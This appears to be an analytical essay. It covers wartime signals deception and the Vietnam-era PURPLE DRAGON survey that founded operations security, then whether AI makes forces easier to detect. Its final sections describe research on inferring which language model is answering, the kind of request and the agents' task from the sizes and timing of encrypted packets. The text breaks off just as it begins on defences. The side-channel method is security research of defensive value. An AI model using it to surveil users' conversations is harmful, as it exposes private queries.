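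American signals troops ran a radio network for this force, with traffic that looked like preparations for a major landing. The traffic had to be convincing because the Germans relied heavily on traffic analysis. When the real headquarters moved to France, it was renamed the 12th Army Group. Operators in England kept using the old name on the air, with subordinate armies that included one that was entirely fictitious. The Germans still treated Normandy as a diversion after the landings began.

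Borrmann and colleagues quote a judgement that radio was the most important of the deception measures, but the evidence does not show how much it achieved on its own. Double agents were passing on the same story. The Allies also bombed German units near Calais, set out dummy tanks and gliders, and stationed real troops opposite Calais. Patton appeared at public gatherings and, in a crowded London hotel, shouted to another general that he would see him in Calais. The Germans had also expected a landing there from the start, so the deception reinforced an existing belief.

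False radio traffic is useful only where the enemy can hear it. The Allies invented a division in Iceland to hide the departure of a real one, but they had to report the fake division to the Germans through double agents because Iceland was too far away for radio deception.

A Soviet army moving to Stalingrad used a smaller version of the Amiens trick. It left a communications group behind to keep up its usual traffic, so the Germans at first had no reason to think it had moved. Then a radio operator who had moved with the army transmitted from the new location. An experienced German listener recognised him and warned his command, which took defensive measures. The ruse was vulnerable because the group left behind could not imitate the individual operators who had moved. Despite the warning, Soviet forces later destroyed the German army at Stalingrad.

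At Jutland, by contrast, Scheer had misled the Admiralty without any invented messages, simply by leaving his call sign in port.

### Why the Americans surveyed themselves

The most systematic attempt to find out what a force was giving away began in Vietnam. In 1965 the United States started two bombing campaigns. ROLLING THUNDER sent fighter-bombers against North Vietnam, while ARC LIGHT sent B-52 heavy bombers, flying from Guam and later also from Okinawa and Thailand, mainly against targets in the South. By the summer of 1966 commanders could see that both were achieving less than expected. Troops who searched areas bombed by B-52s found fewer dead and less wrecked equipment than expected. Either the Americans had poor intelligence about where the enemy was, or the enemy knew when the bombers were coming.

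NSA's *Purple Dragon* (1993), a partly declassified internal history, describes how the agency's analysts found that the enemy knew about American raids in advance. The analysts had been intercepting short, formulaic Morse messages connected with Chinese forces in North Vietnam. On a hunch, Leigh Sawyer, who ran the section, compared the messages with the timetable of the raids and found that they matched closely. The messages also stopped when the United States paused the bombing from 24 December 1965 to 31 January 1966. By early 1966 the analysts could link them to between 80 and 90 per cent of ROLLING THUNDER missions. When Sawyer briefed General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Wheeler slammed his fist on the desk and shouted, "Goddam it, we've been penetrated!"

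The Joint Chiefs gave the problem to the Defense Intelligence Agency, where Rear Admiral Donald Showers set up two groups. The counterintelligence group blamed spies but couldn't suggest a good way to stop them. The communications group blamed American communications, but its members disagreed about how to investigate them. The usual method was to listen to a sample of a unit's radio and telephone traffic and report the unit's mistakes. This caught mistakes only after they happened, and nobody could listen to everything.

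NSA members of the group wanted to trace information through an operation by interviewing everyone who handled it. One of them told Maneki that they wrote this approach into the plan by day and the Air Force representatives rewrote it by night to call for monitoring instead. Showers eventually asked both sides for papers and chose the NSA members' survey. The Joint Chiefs named it PURPLE DRAGON and put Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, in charge.

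### How the survey worked

PURPLE DRAGON began in December 1966 and reported in April 1967. It covered ROLLING THUNDER, ARC LIGHT and BLUE SPRINGS, the last of which was the Air Force's programme of unmanned photographic flights over North Vietnam. Its teams resolved to "put ourselves in the position of the adversary" and to trace each operation from the first idea to its aftermath. They paid particular attention to small details, which they thought could help an enemy as much as large ones.

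About nine teams did the work, each with an officer who knew the kind of operation under study. They read the written orders and communications instructions, interviewed the people involved, then watched the operation and joined in when they could. They also watched supporting work, such as supply and intelligence, because a raid sets off activity in many places before any aircraft takes off. They then compiled three profiles of the operation, covering how it ran, how people communicated during it and how spies might learn of it. A later member of the programme told Maneki that attending briefings was not enough, because "a briefing only tells you what the briefer thinks is happening."

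The method could find leaks that no individual unit would notice. The same man recalled a later survey of reconnaissance flights. Before each flight, refuelling tankers left their normal area and flew towards South Vietnam to meet it, always using the same call signs. The enemy was listening to the tankers, so it knew each time that a reconnaissance flight was coming. The commander of the flights, who was in the United States, did not know this because nobody under him was responsible for looking at the whole operation.

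### The bombers and the drones

Many of the leaks about ARC LIGHT came from rules meant to keep civil aircraft safe. International agreements required crews to file flight plans with air traffic control centres, which published notices to other pilots. Centres in Manila and Saigon sent the bombers' routes, altitudes and times across Southeast Asia hours before each strike. Strategic Air Command, which ran the B-52s, cut the detail in the notices and delayed what it still had to release.

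The American command in Saigon had also been warning villagers before it bombed their areas. It ended the warnings and declared certain areas free-fire zones instead. This removed a source of intelligence for the enemy, but civilians lost warnings they might have used to leave.

Before the survey, North Vietnamese stations broadcast alerts for 34 per cent of B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. By April 1967, they did so for 5 per cent, on average less than thirty minutes ahead. These figures count only alerts from two stations that the NSA had identified. The starting point is slightly uncertain because the NSA history gives the 34 per cent for December 1966 in one place and for the whole year in another.

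Other evidence in the same history suggests that short warnings remained common. American forces broadcast heavy artillery warnings before B-52 strikes to keep their own aircraft clear, giving the target's coordinates and the time of the attack. Enemy listeners understood these messages, which gave them ten to thirty minutes' notice of almost all the strikes. The survey seems mainly to have cut the enemy's warning from hours to minutes, which might still let soldiers reach a shelter but would make it much harder to move a base.

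The BLUE SPRINGS drones flew from C-130 "mother ships" based at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam. After photographing their targets, they came down by parachute, and helicopters from Da Nang caught them in the air. Johnson reports that the enemy was issuing alerts up to 24 hours ahead and that hostile fire was destroying about 70 per cent of the drones.

The leak came from the encrypted messages that Bien Hoa sent to Da Nang before every mission, not from the signals that controlled the drones. When the PURPLE DRAGON team applied traffic analysis to that link, it predicted 18 of 24 missions. The Pacific command's communications staff had a KW-26 encryption machine running between the two bases within a week of learning this. The machine probably helped because it sent a continuous stream of characters. The earlier messages had also been encrypted, but the appearance of a message on the link had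 given the flights away.

Recovery of the drones rose from 35 to 70 per cent. Johnson dates this to November "1977", presumably a misprint for 1967. The improvement is good evidence that the link mattered, though other changes in the war could have contributed.

*NSA Spies Helped Save Drones From a Fiery Death Over Vietnam* (Trevithick, 2015) draws on another NSA history that makes a stronger claim. According to that history, losses fell the day after the link was installed but later rose again because the mother ships were still sending unprotected messages. After the mother ships got secure equipment, enemy action destroyed one or two drones a year, down from two or three a week before the survey. Trevithick also cites an official report that the Air Force lost more than 100 drones between 1970 and 1972 and could firmly attribute only 15 of those losses to enemy fire. Even 15 over that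 period is more than one or two a year, and the cause of many other losses was unknown. He also writes that the enemy had broken the codes, whereas Johnson's account requires only that someone was watching the pattern of messages. The sources agree that better communications saved drones, but they differ on how many and on how the enemy had been finding them.

### Why ROLLING THUNDER was different

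Information about ROLLING THUNDER raids also leaked. The American command in Saigon distributed its detailed orders for each raid to 120 organisations, many of which sent messages of their own that an enemy could tie to take-off times. EB-66 electronic warfare aircraft, which accompanied many of the more dangerous raids, used distinctive call signs. The command shortened the distribution list, and the Air Force changed some call signs.

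Beyond that, the survey made no major recommendations, because North Vietnamese radar could detect the approaching aircraft. The enemy got an average of about thirty minutes' warning of Navy carrier raids and forty-five minutes' warning of Air Force raids, much of it from activity after takeoff. The teams considered changing how tankers communicated during refuelling, but decided this would complicate a difficult manoeuvre without shortening the warning much.

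An enemy's warning time is the longest that any of its sources gives. Suppose that radio chatter reveals a raid 45 minutes ahead and radar reveals it 40 minutes ahead. Complete radio silence then gains the attackers five minutes. If radar reveals the raid 50 minutes ahead, they gain nothing. With the B-52s, by contrast, the survey closed sources that gave many hours' notice, and the remaining sources gave less than thirty minutes. The value of a protective measure therefore depends on what other sources the enemy has, as well as on how bad the leak is.

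Closing a channel may still help even if the enemy gets the same warning time, because several sources that agree can give more confidence than any one alone. An air defence commander who sees aircraft on radar, for example, may want radio intercepts to show which are bombers. Maneki's interviewees do not discuss this, and outsiders cannot tell whether the survey team did, because the agency blacked out most of the history's pages on ROLLING THUNDER. It also removed much of the detail about the other two operations, including some of what the teams found and who was sending the alerts.

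### Leaks that came back

The gains from PURPLE DRAGON rarely lasted. When officers surveyed the same operations again, they found that the enemy had replaced each lost source and that its warning time had gradually returned to its earlier level. This is one of the more reliable findings because Johnson and the NSA history agree on it, even though the agency had an interest in presenting the programme as a success.

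In late 1969, the US 1st Infantry Division captured twelve of the eighteen members of a North Vietnamese listening unit near Saigon, with about 2,000 documents. American analysts had believed that no more than 300 people were intercepting Allied communications in South Vietnam. After the capture, they estimated at least 4,000, and perhaps 5,000. One platoon of 69 people had reported an average of 500 intercepted messages a day. The interceptors' best source was ordinary speech over unprotected radios, and prisoners described interception as the easiest, safest and fastest way to get intelligence.

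Radio was only one of their sources. Villagers rang gongs or lit fires when troops approached, and agents worked as drivers, vendors and bar staff near American bases. Observers could tell that a B-52 strike was likely when some types of reconnaissance aircraft appeared over an area. A captured North Vietnamese lieutenant colonel said American operations in one area came at such regular intervals that he could estimate the likelihood of the next from the time since the last.

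American commanders found these habits harder to change than their codes. The Saigon command never varied take-off times, refuelling points or approach routes enough to confuse the North Vietnamese, and the tankers kept to a routine throughout the war. One of Maneki's interviewees blamed the services for judging commanders by how many patrols they had run, and thought they should have been judged by how often they had fooled the enemy. US Army helicopters in South Korea also kept to a predictable schedule. They landed troops south of the Demilitarized Zone to stop North Korean infiltrators on only one day a week, alternating between Wednesdays and Thursdays, and always took them out after twenty-four hours.

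### From PURPLE DRAGON to operations security

After the first survey, Sharp gave the team a permanent place on his operations staff. One of its founders told Maneki that he thought of the work as operations analysis, but too many groups already used that name, and the NSA would not have let him join a unit without security among its aims. The team chose "operations security" instead, partly because the acronym OPSEC was catchy. OPSEC means studying one's own operations as an enemy would see them and then removing what gives them away. In 1968 Wheeler ordered the major American commands to set up OPSEC organisations, and twenty years later President Ronald Reagan extended the requirement to civilian agencies with national security work.

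The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's *The National OPSEC Program* (1990) sets out the formal method in five steps. An organisation identifies the few facts that would do serious harm in an enemy's hands, works out who wants them and how they might collect them, looks for places where its own activity gives them away, assesses the risk, and chooses countermeasures. The details that give these facts away are usually not secret themselves, such as a supply order, a budget line or a maintenance schedule, and ordinary security rules often leave them unprotected.

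A manager chooses countermeasures by weighing the damage that losing the information would do, and the probability that an adversary will collect and use it, against how much protecting it would hamper the operation. If a leak would reduce an operation's effectiveness by 100 units and has a one-in-five chance of reaching someone who can use it, a measure that closes it completely is worth using as long as it reduces effectiveness by less than 20 units. In practice nobody can put exact numbers on the damage or the probability. The decision belongs to the person responsible for the mission rather than to a security officer, because that person must live with the effects of both the leak and the countermeasure. Sometimes no practical measure can hide the information, and the manager must then accept a less effective operation or cancel it.

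## Does adding AI make forces easier to detect and locate?

An enemy can detect the equipment around an AI model, such as the sensors that feed it, the radios that carry its data, and the computers and generators that keep it running, but not the model itself, which is only a file of numbers. Adding a model often means adding more of this equipment. It can also let a force switch off a radio it used to need, because a machine on the spot can do the work of a distant operator or analyst. Whether the force becomes easier or harder to detect depends mostly on where the model runs and how much data it still has to send.

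### Command posts in Ukraine

The best-known evidence comes from Chornobaivka, an airfield near Kherson that Russian forces occupied for most of 2022. *The Graveyard of Command Posts* (Beagle, Slider and Arrol, 2023) counts 22 Ukrainian attacks there in eight months on Russian headquarters, including those of two armies, and the units under them. The paper, written by three US Army officers, warns that Western command posts are also easy to find because of their tents, antennas, vehicles and dozens of generators.

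Beagle and colleagues attribute the strikes at Chornobaivka to "multidomain targeting", meaning several kinds of sensor and weapon working together, so the case does not show how many command posts Ukraine found from their radio emissions. The Russians also kept using the same airfield, and after the first few strikes the Ukrainians knew where to look. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Chornobaivka to illustrate how emissions expose headquarters, which goes further than Beagle and colleagues' account.

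Two US Army signal officers gave more direct testimony in August 2026, after serving with the Germany-based group that organises support for Ukraine. First Lieutenant R. Forrest Ansell Jr. said that every antenna, every cable on the ground and "even the heat from our generators" could lead to an attack within minutes. DefenseScoop's *Back from Ukraine support mission* also reports that Ukrainian troops had local firms make thermal covers for their Starlink satellite terminals, whose heat was exposing their positions. The covers are persuasive evidence that the problem was real, since troops short of money and time would be unlikely to buy them otherwise. But the officers gave no figures for how many positions the Russians found through radio, heat or drone cameras. Armada International, a defence magazine, describes as anecdotal the evidence that Russian forces can turn a located signal into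 an artillery target within minutes.

None of this shows that AI made the posts easier to find, because large headquarters were already conspicuous. Beagle and colleagues reproduce an image of the radio emissions of an American brigade training in California, in which the command posts and supply sites are the brightest patches. The unit that plays the enemy there uses such images to target visiting brigades. Any extra transmitter or generator that AI requires would add to a headquarters' existing signature.

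### Smaller headquarters and more links

The US Army's response is to break up its headquarters. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes two stages. The first, C2 Fix, gave several divisions more mobile communications as an immediate reaction to the war in Ukraine. The second, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), has four layers: radios and satellite links, computing and storage, shared data with AI services, and the applications that soldiers use. The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of September 2032.

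The 4th Infantry Division, which tested NGC2, used to fight from three large command posts, largely because the satellite dishes were there. By May 2026 it had spread its staff across many small sites that kept in touch by voice, text and shared digital maps. Its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, could switch to whichever type of network was most common nearby. DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum* quotes him as saying that an enemy would now be looking for "a needle in a stack of needles".

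Dispersing staff removes the one large target, but they then need a link at every site and use radio for conversations they used to have in person. Major Dave Hickox, who ran one of the nodes, said he would previously have needed to sit beside his colleagues to do the same work. A vehicle parked near a building can use fibre-optic cable instead, as Ellis's could for about a quarter of a mile, but Ansell warned that sensors can spot exposed cables from space.

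How much remote AI adds to this traffic depends on what the staff send. A 1,000-word request to a language model takes up about 6 kilobytes, so 500 requests come to 3 megabytes, roughly the size of one high-quality photograph. If a post already has a satellite link open, written questions will hardly change how long it transmits. But a post that streams drone video to a remote model transmits for as long as the drone is filming. The model's answers reveal less about the post's position than the requests do, because a satellite sends them down over a wide area.

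Some units have little choice about using a link. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army, said that storage and computing power place almost no constraint on AI at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story" (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). A forward unit must use a smaller model or reach a larger one over a link. In their chart of command-post design, Beagle and colleagues list greater bandwidth and "more access to cloud-based data" among the things that make a post effective, and smaller electromagnetic signatures among those that help it survive. They attribute this trade-off to current equipment and expect better designs to reduce it.

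The Army now says that its new network does so. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), a press release, NGC2 gives soldiers AI and modern applications along with communications that allow "greater dispersion and survivability". The release contains no measurements of how often an enemy could find the new nodes. The public accounts of the exercises give a mixed picture:

- At Fort Irwin in July 2026, about 10,000 soldiers tried the system in the desert. They liked the live tracking of locations and some of the AI tools, but equipment overheated and connections often dropped. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) describes a smaller signature as one of the prototype's purposes and does not report whether it achieved one.
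- In an exercise called Ivy Mass that spring, Army engineers used a device wired into vehicles' communications to imitate jamming without transmitting anything. Feeney (2026), in *Emulating the invisible threat*, reports that soldiers filed hundreds of reports about overcoming interference, against two or three in a typical exercise. This tested whether the network kept working, and a device that emits nothing could not test whether an enemy would find it.
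- In the same exercise, the battalion playing the enemy discovered that the division could detect its drones and jamming equipment fairly accurately once they came within a certain distance. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, moved the nodes that communicated most farther away, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces*. He described the right amount of dispersion as "uncomfortably dispersed".

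Brasher's experience is the most useful of the three because the division detected his equipment and he had to respond. It supports keeping equipment at a distance and transmitting less near the front, neither of which requires AI.

Justin Lynch, an analyst at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, doubts that dispersion and mobility are enough. Hickox's node took about 30 minutes to set up or pack away, and Lynch pointed out that this is little help if drones can find and strike a target within seconds. He thought command posts had survived best when they hid among a city's buildings and ordinary radio traffic, or went underground. The training area in Colorado was mostly empty country, and reporters saw only one enemy drone there in two days, so the exercise was an easy test of dispersion and mobility.

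### Heat and power

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Suppose a forward server draws 1 kilowatt and its generator turns 30 per cent of the energy in its fuel into electricity. The generator then burns about 3.3 kilowatts of fuel, so it gives off about 2.3 kilowatts of heat on top of the server's 1 kilowatt. Air conditioning adds more heat. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that reducing the energy used in computing also reduces the heat signature of deployed units.

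It is harder to say whether AI raises a headquarters' total power use. An opinion article in 19FortyFive argues that command posts are adding electronics, power and emissions, and becoming more effective but less likely to survive. Lieutenant Colonel Tim Chess of the 4th Infantry Division said his new node used "significantly less power" than before. Both could be right, since a small node can use less power than an old headquarters even if its AI equipment uses more than the equipment it replaced. Neither source gives figures, and a fair comparison would have to total the power used at all the nodes.

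In Small Wars Journal's *The Power Trap* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, divides military AI into three groups by its need for power and connections:

1. Systems that work from plans computed beforehand, such as some tools for coordinating drone swarms, need little power on board.
2. Systems that recognise targets on board need steady computing power but send little.
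3. Systems that rely on distant computers, such as language models that support decisions, need a continuous connection with high capacity.

Mako worries most about hybrid systems, which use a distant computer until jamming cuts the link, then switch to their own. He writes that in recent Pacific exercises, drones that once stayed up for hours quickly ran down their batteries after switching. He gives no flight times or exercise names, so the claim is hard to assess.

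A rough calculation suggests that the computer's power draw would matter much more for some aircraft than others. With a 500 watt-hour battery and a computer that draws 25 watts, a small helicopter-like drone that needs 250 watts to hover would stay up for about 1 hour 50 minutes instead of 2 hours. An efficient winged drone with the same equipment that needs only 50 watts to fly would drop from 10 hours to under 7. Turning off a video transmitter would recover some of the lost flight time. Large crewed vehicles and ships can absorb the extra demand more easily because they generate their own power, according to Mako.

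### Sending a result instead of a recording

A radio's transmission time is the amount of data divided by the speed of the link. Ten minutes of video at 2 megabits per second is 1,200 megabits, which takes two minutes to send over a 10-megabit-per-second link. If an onboard model processes the video and sends only a 1,000-byte report of what it detected and where, the same link can send the report in less than a thousandth of a second. Setting up the connection and checking for errors take longer than that, but the total can still be a small fraction of the time needed for video.

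Less airtime gives a listener fewer chances to notice a signal or take a bearing on it, but the sender can still be detected, as the U-boats' short signals showed. Short reports, like the U-boats' codebooks, can convey only what somebody foresaw. A model can label only what its training prepared it to recognise, and an officer who receives the word "tank" cannot check it against the picture. Sending one small image with the report is a compromise. A 100-kilobyte image would take less than a tenth of a second on the same link.

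CSIS argues that processing data close to the sensors that collect it makes command posts less visible and less dependent on their networks. Local processing should reduce transmissions, but CSIS offers no measurements of how much harder it makes a command post to find. The benefit also depends on the force not adding more sensors. If each sensor sends a hundredth as much data as before but the force fields ten times as many, total traffic falls to a tenth, while the enemy has ten times as many transmitters to look for.

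That kind of growth is plausible. Ansell said Ukrainian soldiers produce more than 600 terabytes of data a day, or about 7 gigabytes every second. He said this puts a heavy load on the network and forces the Ukrainians to rely on AI to analyse the data. AI can thus reduce the data that leaves each sensor while making it worthwhile to collect far more. People can also cut traffic without AI. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the US Army was reviewing what data each level of command needed, from corps to platoon, and deciding the "minimum essential products" for each.

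### Drones that finish without a link

The operator of a remotely piloted drone normally transmits commands to it, and the drone transmits video back. An enemy that measures the direction of the command signal may find the operator, who is usually harder to replace than the drone. If the enemy detects the video signal, it learns that a drone is coming and roughly where it is. It can also try to jam either signal.

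If a drone can complete its task alone, both the drone and its operator can keep their transmitters off. Loading orders before launch avoids radio traffic, as sending orders by courier did for the Japanese carriers before Pearl Harbor. But the drone's engine still makes noise and heat, and radar and cameras can still see it, so radio silence may gain as little surprise as it would have for the ROLLING THUNDER raids. The operator benefits most, because radar that tracks the drone does not reveal where the operator is.

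Many drones in use are only partly autonomous. Those that Russia and Ukraine use with machine vision for the final approach depend on an operator until then, so the operator may already have transmitted for most of the flight. CSIS describes drone swarms in Ukraine that coordinate their routes and attacks locally when outside communications fail. Unless each drone follows a plan made in advance, some of that coordination probably requires the drones to signal to one another. These signals can be weaker than a link to a distant base, but an enemy close to the swarm might still detect them.

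The case that AI reduces detectability is strongest for drones that need no link at all, because it follows directly from turning off a transmitter. For headquarters it rests mainly on what officers and suppliers expect:

| Kind of system | Likely effect of AI on its signature | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that needs no link after launch | Removes the radio signals of drone and operator; heat, noise and radar reflection remain | Sound in principle; no published comparison of how often an enemy detects each kind |
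| Drone that uses AI only in the last part of its flight | Removes the signal for that part | Combat use in Ukraine; the effect on detection is unmeasured |
| Sensor that sends short reports | Cuts airtime but adds some heat and battery drain | The arithmetic is clear; the gain in the field is an assertion |
| Command post that sends video or other sensor data to a remote model | Lengthens transmissions from the post | Plausible; no published measurements |
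| Command post that runs models on site | Can cut transmissions but adds heat and generator load | Officers' statements, which conflict on power |

### AI as the listener's tool

To stay hidden while transmitting, a force depends on listeners having too many signals to examine. Analysts used to spend hours or days sorting intercepts by hand, as American listeners did with Japanese call signs in the 1930s. Machine learning can speed up the first sort. A model trained on recordings of known transmitters looks for similar patterns in new recordings and can suggest whether a signal came from, say, a radar or a radio. Some research also tries to recognise individual transmitters, because small differences in manufacture can leave traces in the signal.

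Such a tool can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose an area contains 10,000 transmitters, 10 of which belong to headquarters, and a model correctly flags 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 9 headquarters transmitters and about 100 others. Most of its alarms are false, but analysts now have about 109 signals to study instead of 10,000. At one minute each, that cuts the work from about a week of continuous effort to less than two hours. If a second, independent source such as aerial photographs had the same error rates, checking the 109 against it would leave about 8 headquarters and one false alarm.

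This weakens the protection of being one signal among thousands, especially against an enemy that can combine several sources quickly, but doesn't remove it. If headquarters use the same equipment in the same way as everyone else, a model has little to distinguish them by and makes more errors. Dispersed nodes that resemble each other may therefore be harder to detect than a large command post hidden in heavy traffic, provided their staff don't transmit noticeably more than their neighbours.

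The error rates in that example are invented, and how well real systems perform is uncertain. *AI-Driven Tactical Communications and Networking for Defense* (Monzon Baeza, Parada and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier work on military AI and found that many studies, including one on deep learning for electronic warfare, stayed within theory or controlled environments. Success there is weak evidence that a system will work on a battlefield, where receivers differ, transmitters move, many signals overlap, and an enemy may use equipment that was missing from the training data. A model may also have learned to recognize the recording conditions rather than the transmitters.

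Armed forces clearly want this capability. The US Air Force's Air University lists *Implementing ML & AI for Automatic ELINT Identification* as a research question. ELINT, or electronic intelligence, comes from signals such as radar rather than conversation. According to the university, automated equipment on reconnaissance flights has trouble telling transmitters on the surface from those in the air. Human operators can eventually tell them apart, but the university warns that the delay would probably cause "massive" American losses in a war. This is good evidence that existing tools fell short, but it provides no evidence that AI has since fixed them. The lack of public results is also poor evidence that such tools fail, because intelligence services have little reason to publish a tool that works.

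The same sorting could help a force see itself as an enemy would, as the PURPLE DRAGON teams tried to do by interview and observation. At Ivy Mass, the 4th Infantry Division was short of even the basic equipment for this. Its electronic warfare specialists wanted more instruments for detecting their own side's signals, and Warrant Officer Jacob Wiley told DefenseScoop that he thought he "should be fine" but could not measure the emissions at his own location.

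## Can encrypted traffic reveal which AI model is in use and for what?

An enemy who picks up the emissions that Wiley could not measure learns where a unit is, and one who also records the unit's traffic may learn what it is doing with AI, even if the traffic is encrypted. Since 2024 researchers have shown that the sizes and timing of encrypted packets, the small blocks in which a network carries data, can reveal which language model someone is using, roughly what they asked it, and what task a team of AI agents is working on. This research is the closest modern parallel to the work of radio analysts, who drew similar conclusions from call signs and schedules.

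### Why a streamed answer leaves a pattern

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token based on those before it. A long answer can take many seconds, so most chatbots stream it, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading.

Web services normally protect the stream with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic. TLS hides what each piece says but, with the ciphers in common use, barely changes its size. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express this as a formula:

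size of the encrypted piece = size of the original piece + a constant

Suppose a model answers "The convoy leaves at dawn", and the service sends each word separately with a constant 100 bytes of overhead. Each word after the first includes the space before it, so the pieces are 3, 7, 7, 3 and 5 characters long, and an observer records 103, 107, 107, 103 and 105 bytes. Subtracting the 100 bytes gives the length of each piece. "The tanker sailed in June" would produce the same record, so a record of five words is very weak evidence of what the answer said. An answer of several hundred words leaves a much longer record, which far fewer plausible texts would fit.

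In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to guess sentences that matched the lengths recorded from encrypted traffic. They reconstructed 27 per cent of an AI assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53 per cent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised AI agents in company networks.

Timing adds more information. Models differ in size and design, so they take different amounts of time to produce a token, and each has a characteristic rhythm, somewhat like a Morse operator's keying style. Many services also use speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them all at once. More drafted tokens pass the check when the text is predictable, so the number that arrive together depends partly on what the answer says.

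None of this requires a flaw in the encryption. McDonald and Bar Or trace the leak to three ordinary design choices: models write in sequence, services stream the result, and TLS preserves the size of the data. If a service sent the whole answer in one block, an observer would learn little more than its total length and the time it took, but the user would see nothing until the answer was finished.

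### Naming the model, the request and the task

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) measured several of these leaks on a single dataset, published in September 2026. They ran ten openly available models on their own server and wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic, technical explanation and adversarial requests. They sent every prompt to every model 100 times, for a total of 60,000 exchanges.

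They also recorded teams of two to five AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, fixing software, clinical reasoning and analysing contracts. In some runs a central planner directed the team, and in others the agents talked directly to one another. All the agents used the same small model, so differences in their traffic came from the task and how the team was organised.

The imagined observer sees only the time, size and direction of each packet. Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on some of the recordings and tested it on prompts or tasks that it had not met in training. The summary at the head of their paper gives higher scores than the detailed results do:

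| What the classifier had to name | Score from guessing | Score in the summary | Score in the detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models was answering | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of 6 kinds of request the user had made | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Which of 10 kinds of task the agents were doing | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% without a planner, 86.0% with one |

The summary also counts 2,838 agent runs where the body of the paper counts 3,970, and the paper does not explain either difference. The detailed figures are safer to use because the paper shows how they were derived, though both sets are far better than guessing.

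The models were easiest to tell apart by their bursts, meaning runs of packets travelling in the same direction. Bursts alone identified the model 94.2 per cent of the time, compared with 30.2 per cent for measures of total volume. Picking out one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and Pouryousef and colleagues estimated that the sizes of the bursts in the model's answers carried 3.02 bits. The remaining 0.30 bits correspond to a choice between about 1.2 models (2 to the power 0.30), so burst sizes alone are nearly enough to identify the model.

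Two of the ten models were built on the same base model, and the classifier still recognised them 100 and 96.7 per cent of the time. It more often confused two models with different designs. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as a fingerprint of the whole deployed system, including the model, its later training and the way it breaks up text. They conclude that an operator cannot prevent recognition just by keeping the model's details secret.

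The type of request was harder to identify, and the first results were partly an artefact of the data. A request to summarise a text contains the text, so the typical one took 1,388 bytes, against fewer than 300 for every other category. A classifier given only the requests was right 51.7 per cent of the time, largely because their lengths differed. Pouryousef and colleagues then used only the answers, which gave the 67.4 per cent in the table. The classifier most often confused code and mathematics, since both produce long answers in steps. The researchers trained a separate version for each model, which requires knowing which model is answering, and a real observer might not know that.

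An observer could identify the task from a single agent's traffic 66.5 per cent of the time in teams without a planner and 78.0 per cent in teams with one. Observing up to four agents raised these figures to 84.3 and 85.9 per cent. With every measure of size removed, the observer could still identify the task from the timing and order of the exchanges 54.0 and 58.7 per cent of the time, so hiding packet sizes would not have been enough to conceal it.

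Pouryousef and colleagues tried two cheap countermeasures that need no change to the network, and tested them on the task of naming the model:

- They reworded each prompt automatically while keeping its meaning. Accuracy fell from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent.
- They changed the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words. Accuracy fell to between 75.0 and 88.8 per cent, depending on the value, and did not fall steadily as the temperature moved further from the original.

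Both scores are still many times better than guessing. They may also overstate how well the countermeasures work, because the classifier was trained on unaltered traffic and might recover some accuracy if trained on altered traffic. Increasing the number of candidate models reduced accuracy even less, from 98.5 per cent with five models to 92.2 per cent with twenty.

### Picking out a single topic

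An intelligence service would often care more about finding a few conversations on one subject than about identifying the general kind of request. In a November 2025 paper, McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether encrypted traffic can reveal such conversations. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and put each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers, holding out 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

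The researchers scored the classifiers on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of target conversations that the classifier catches. The combined score exceeded 98 per cent for 17 of the 28 models. It was between 82 and 84 per cent for Google's Gemini models and between 71 and 78 per cent for Amazon's Nova models.

Those scores came from a test in which about half the conversations were about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to a more realistic case, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that a classifier could catch between 5 and 20 per cent of the target conversations with 100 per cent precision, meaning no false alarms. For eight of these models, it could catch half.

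The 100 per cent is much less secure than it looks. When half the target conversations are caught, the projected precision for every model is either 100 per cent or at most 10.5 per cent. A small test would produce that jump, and the figures fit one with about 2,300 unrelated conversations, in which a single false alarm scales up to about four in every 10,000. With only half the targets caught, four false alarms per target conversation give a precision of about 10 per cent. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000 would probably pass such a test without an error, but in the projected case it would raise two false alarms for every target conversation. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, and Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), the company's blog post on the work, says the amount and variety of the data limit the estimates.

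The 100 versions were also rewordings of nearly the same question, so the answers probably resembled one another more than real conversations on a subject would. Other results suggest that a patient observer could do better than these tests did. When McDonald and Bar Or collected over 121,000 conversations with one model, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. McDonald and Bar Or did not test multi-turn conversations or several conversations by the same person, either of which might give an observer more information.

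### Defences and the providers' response

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that was both very exposed and hard to protect:

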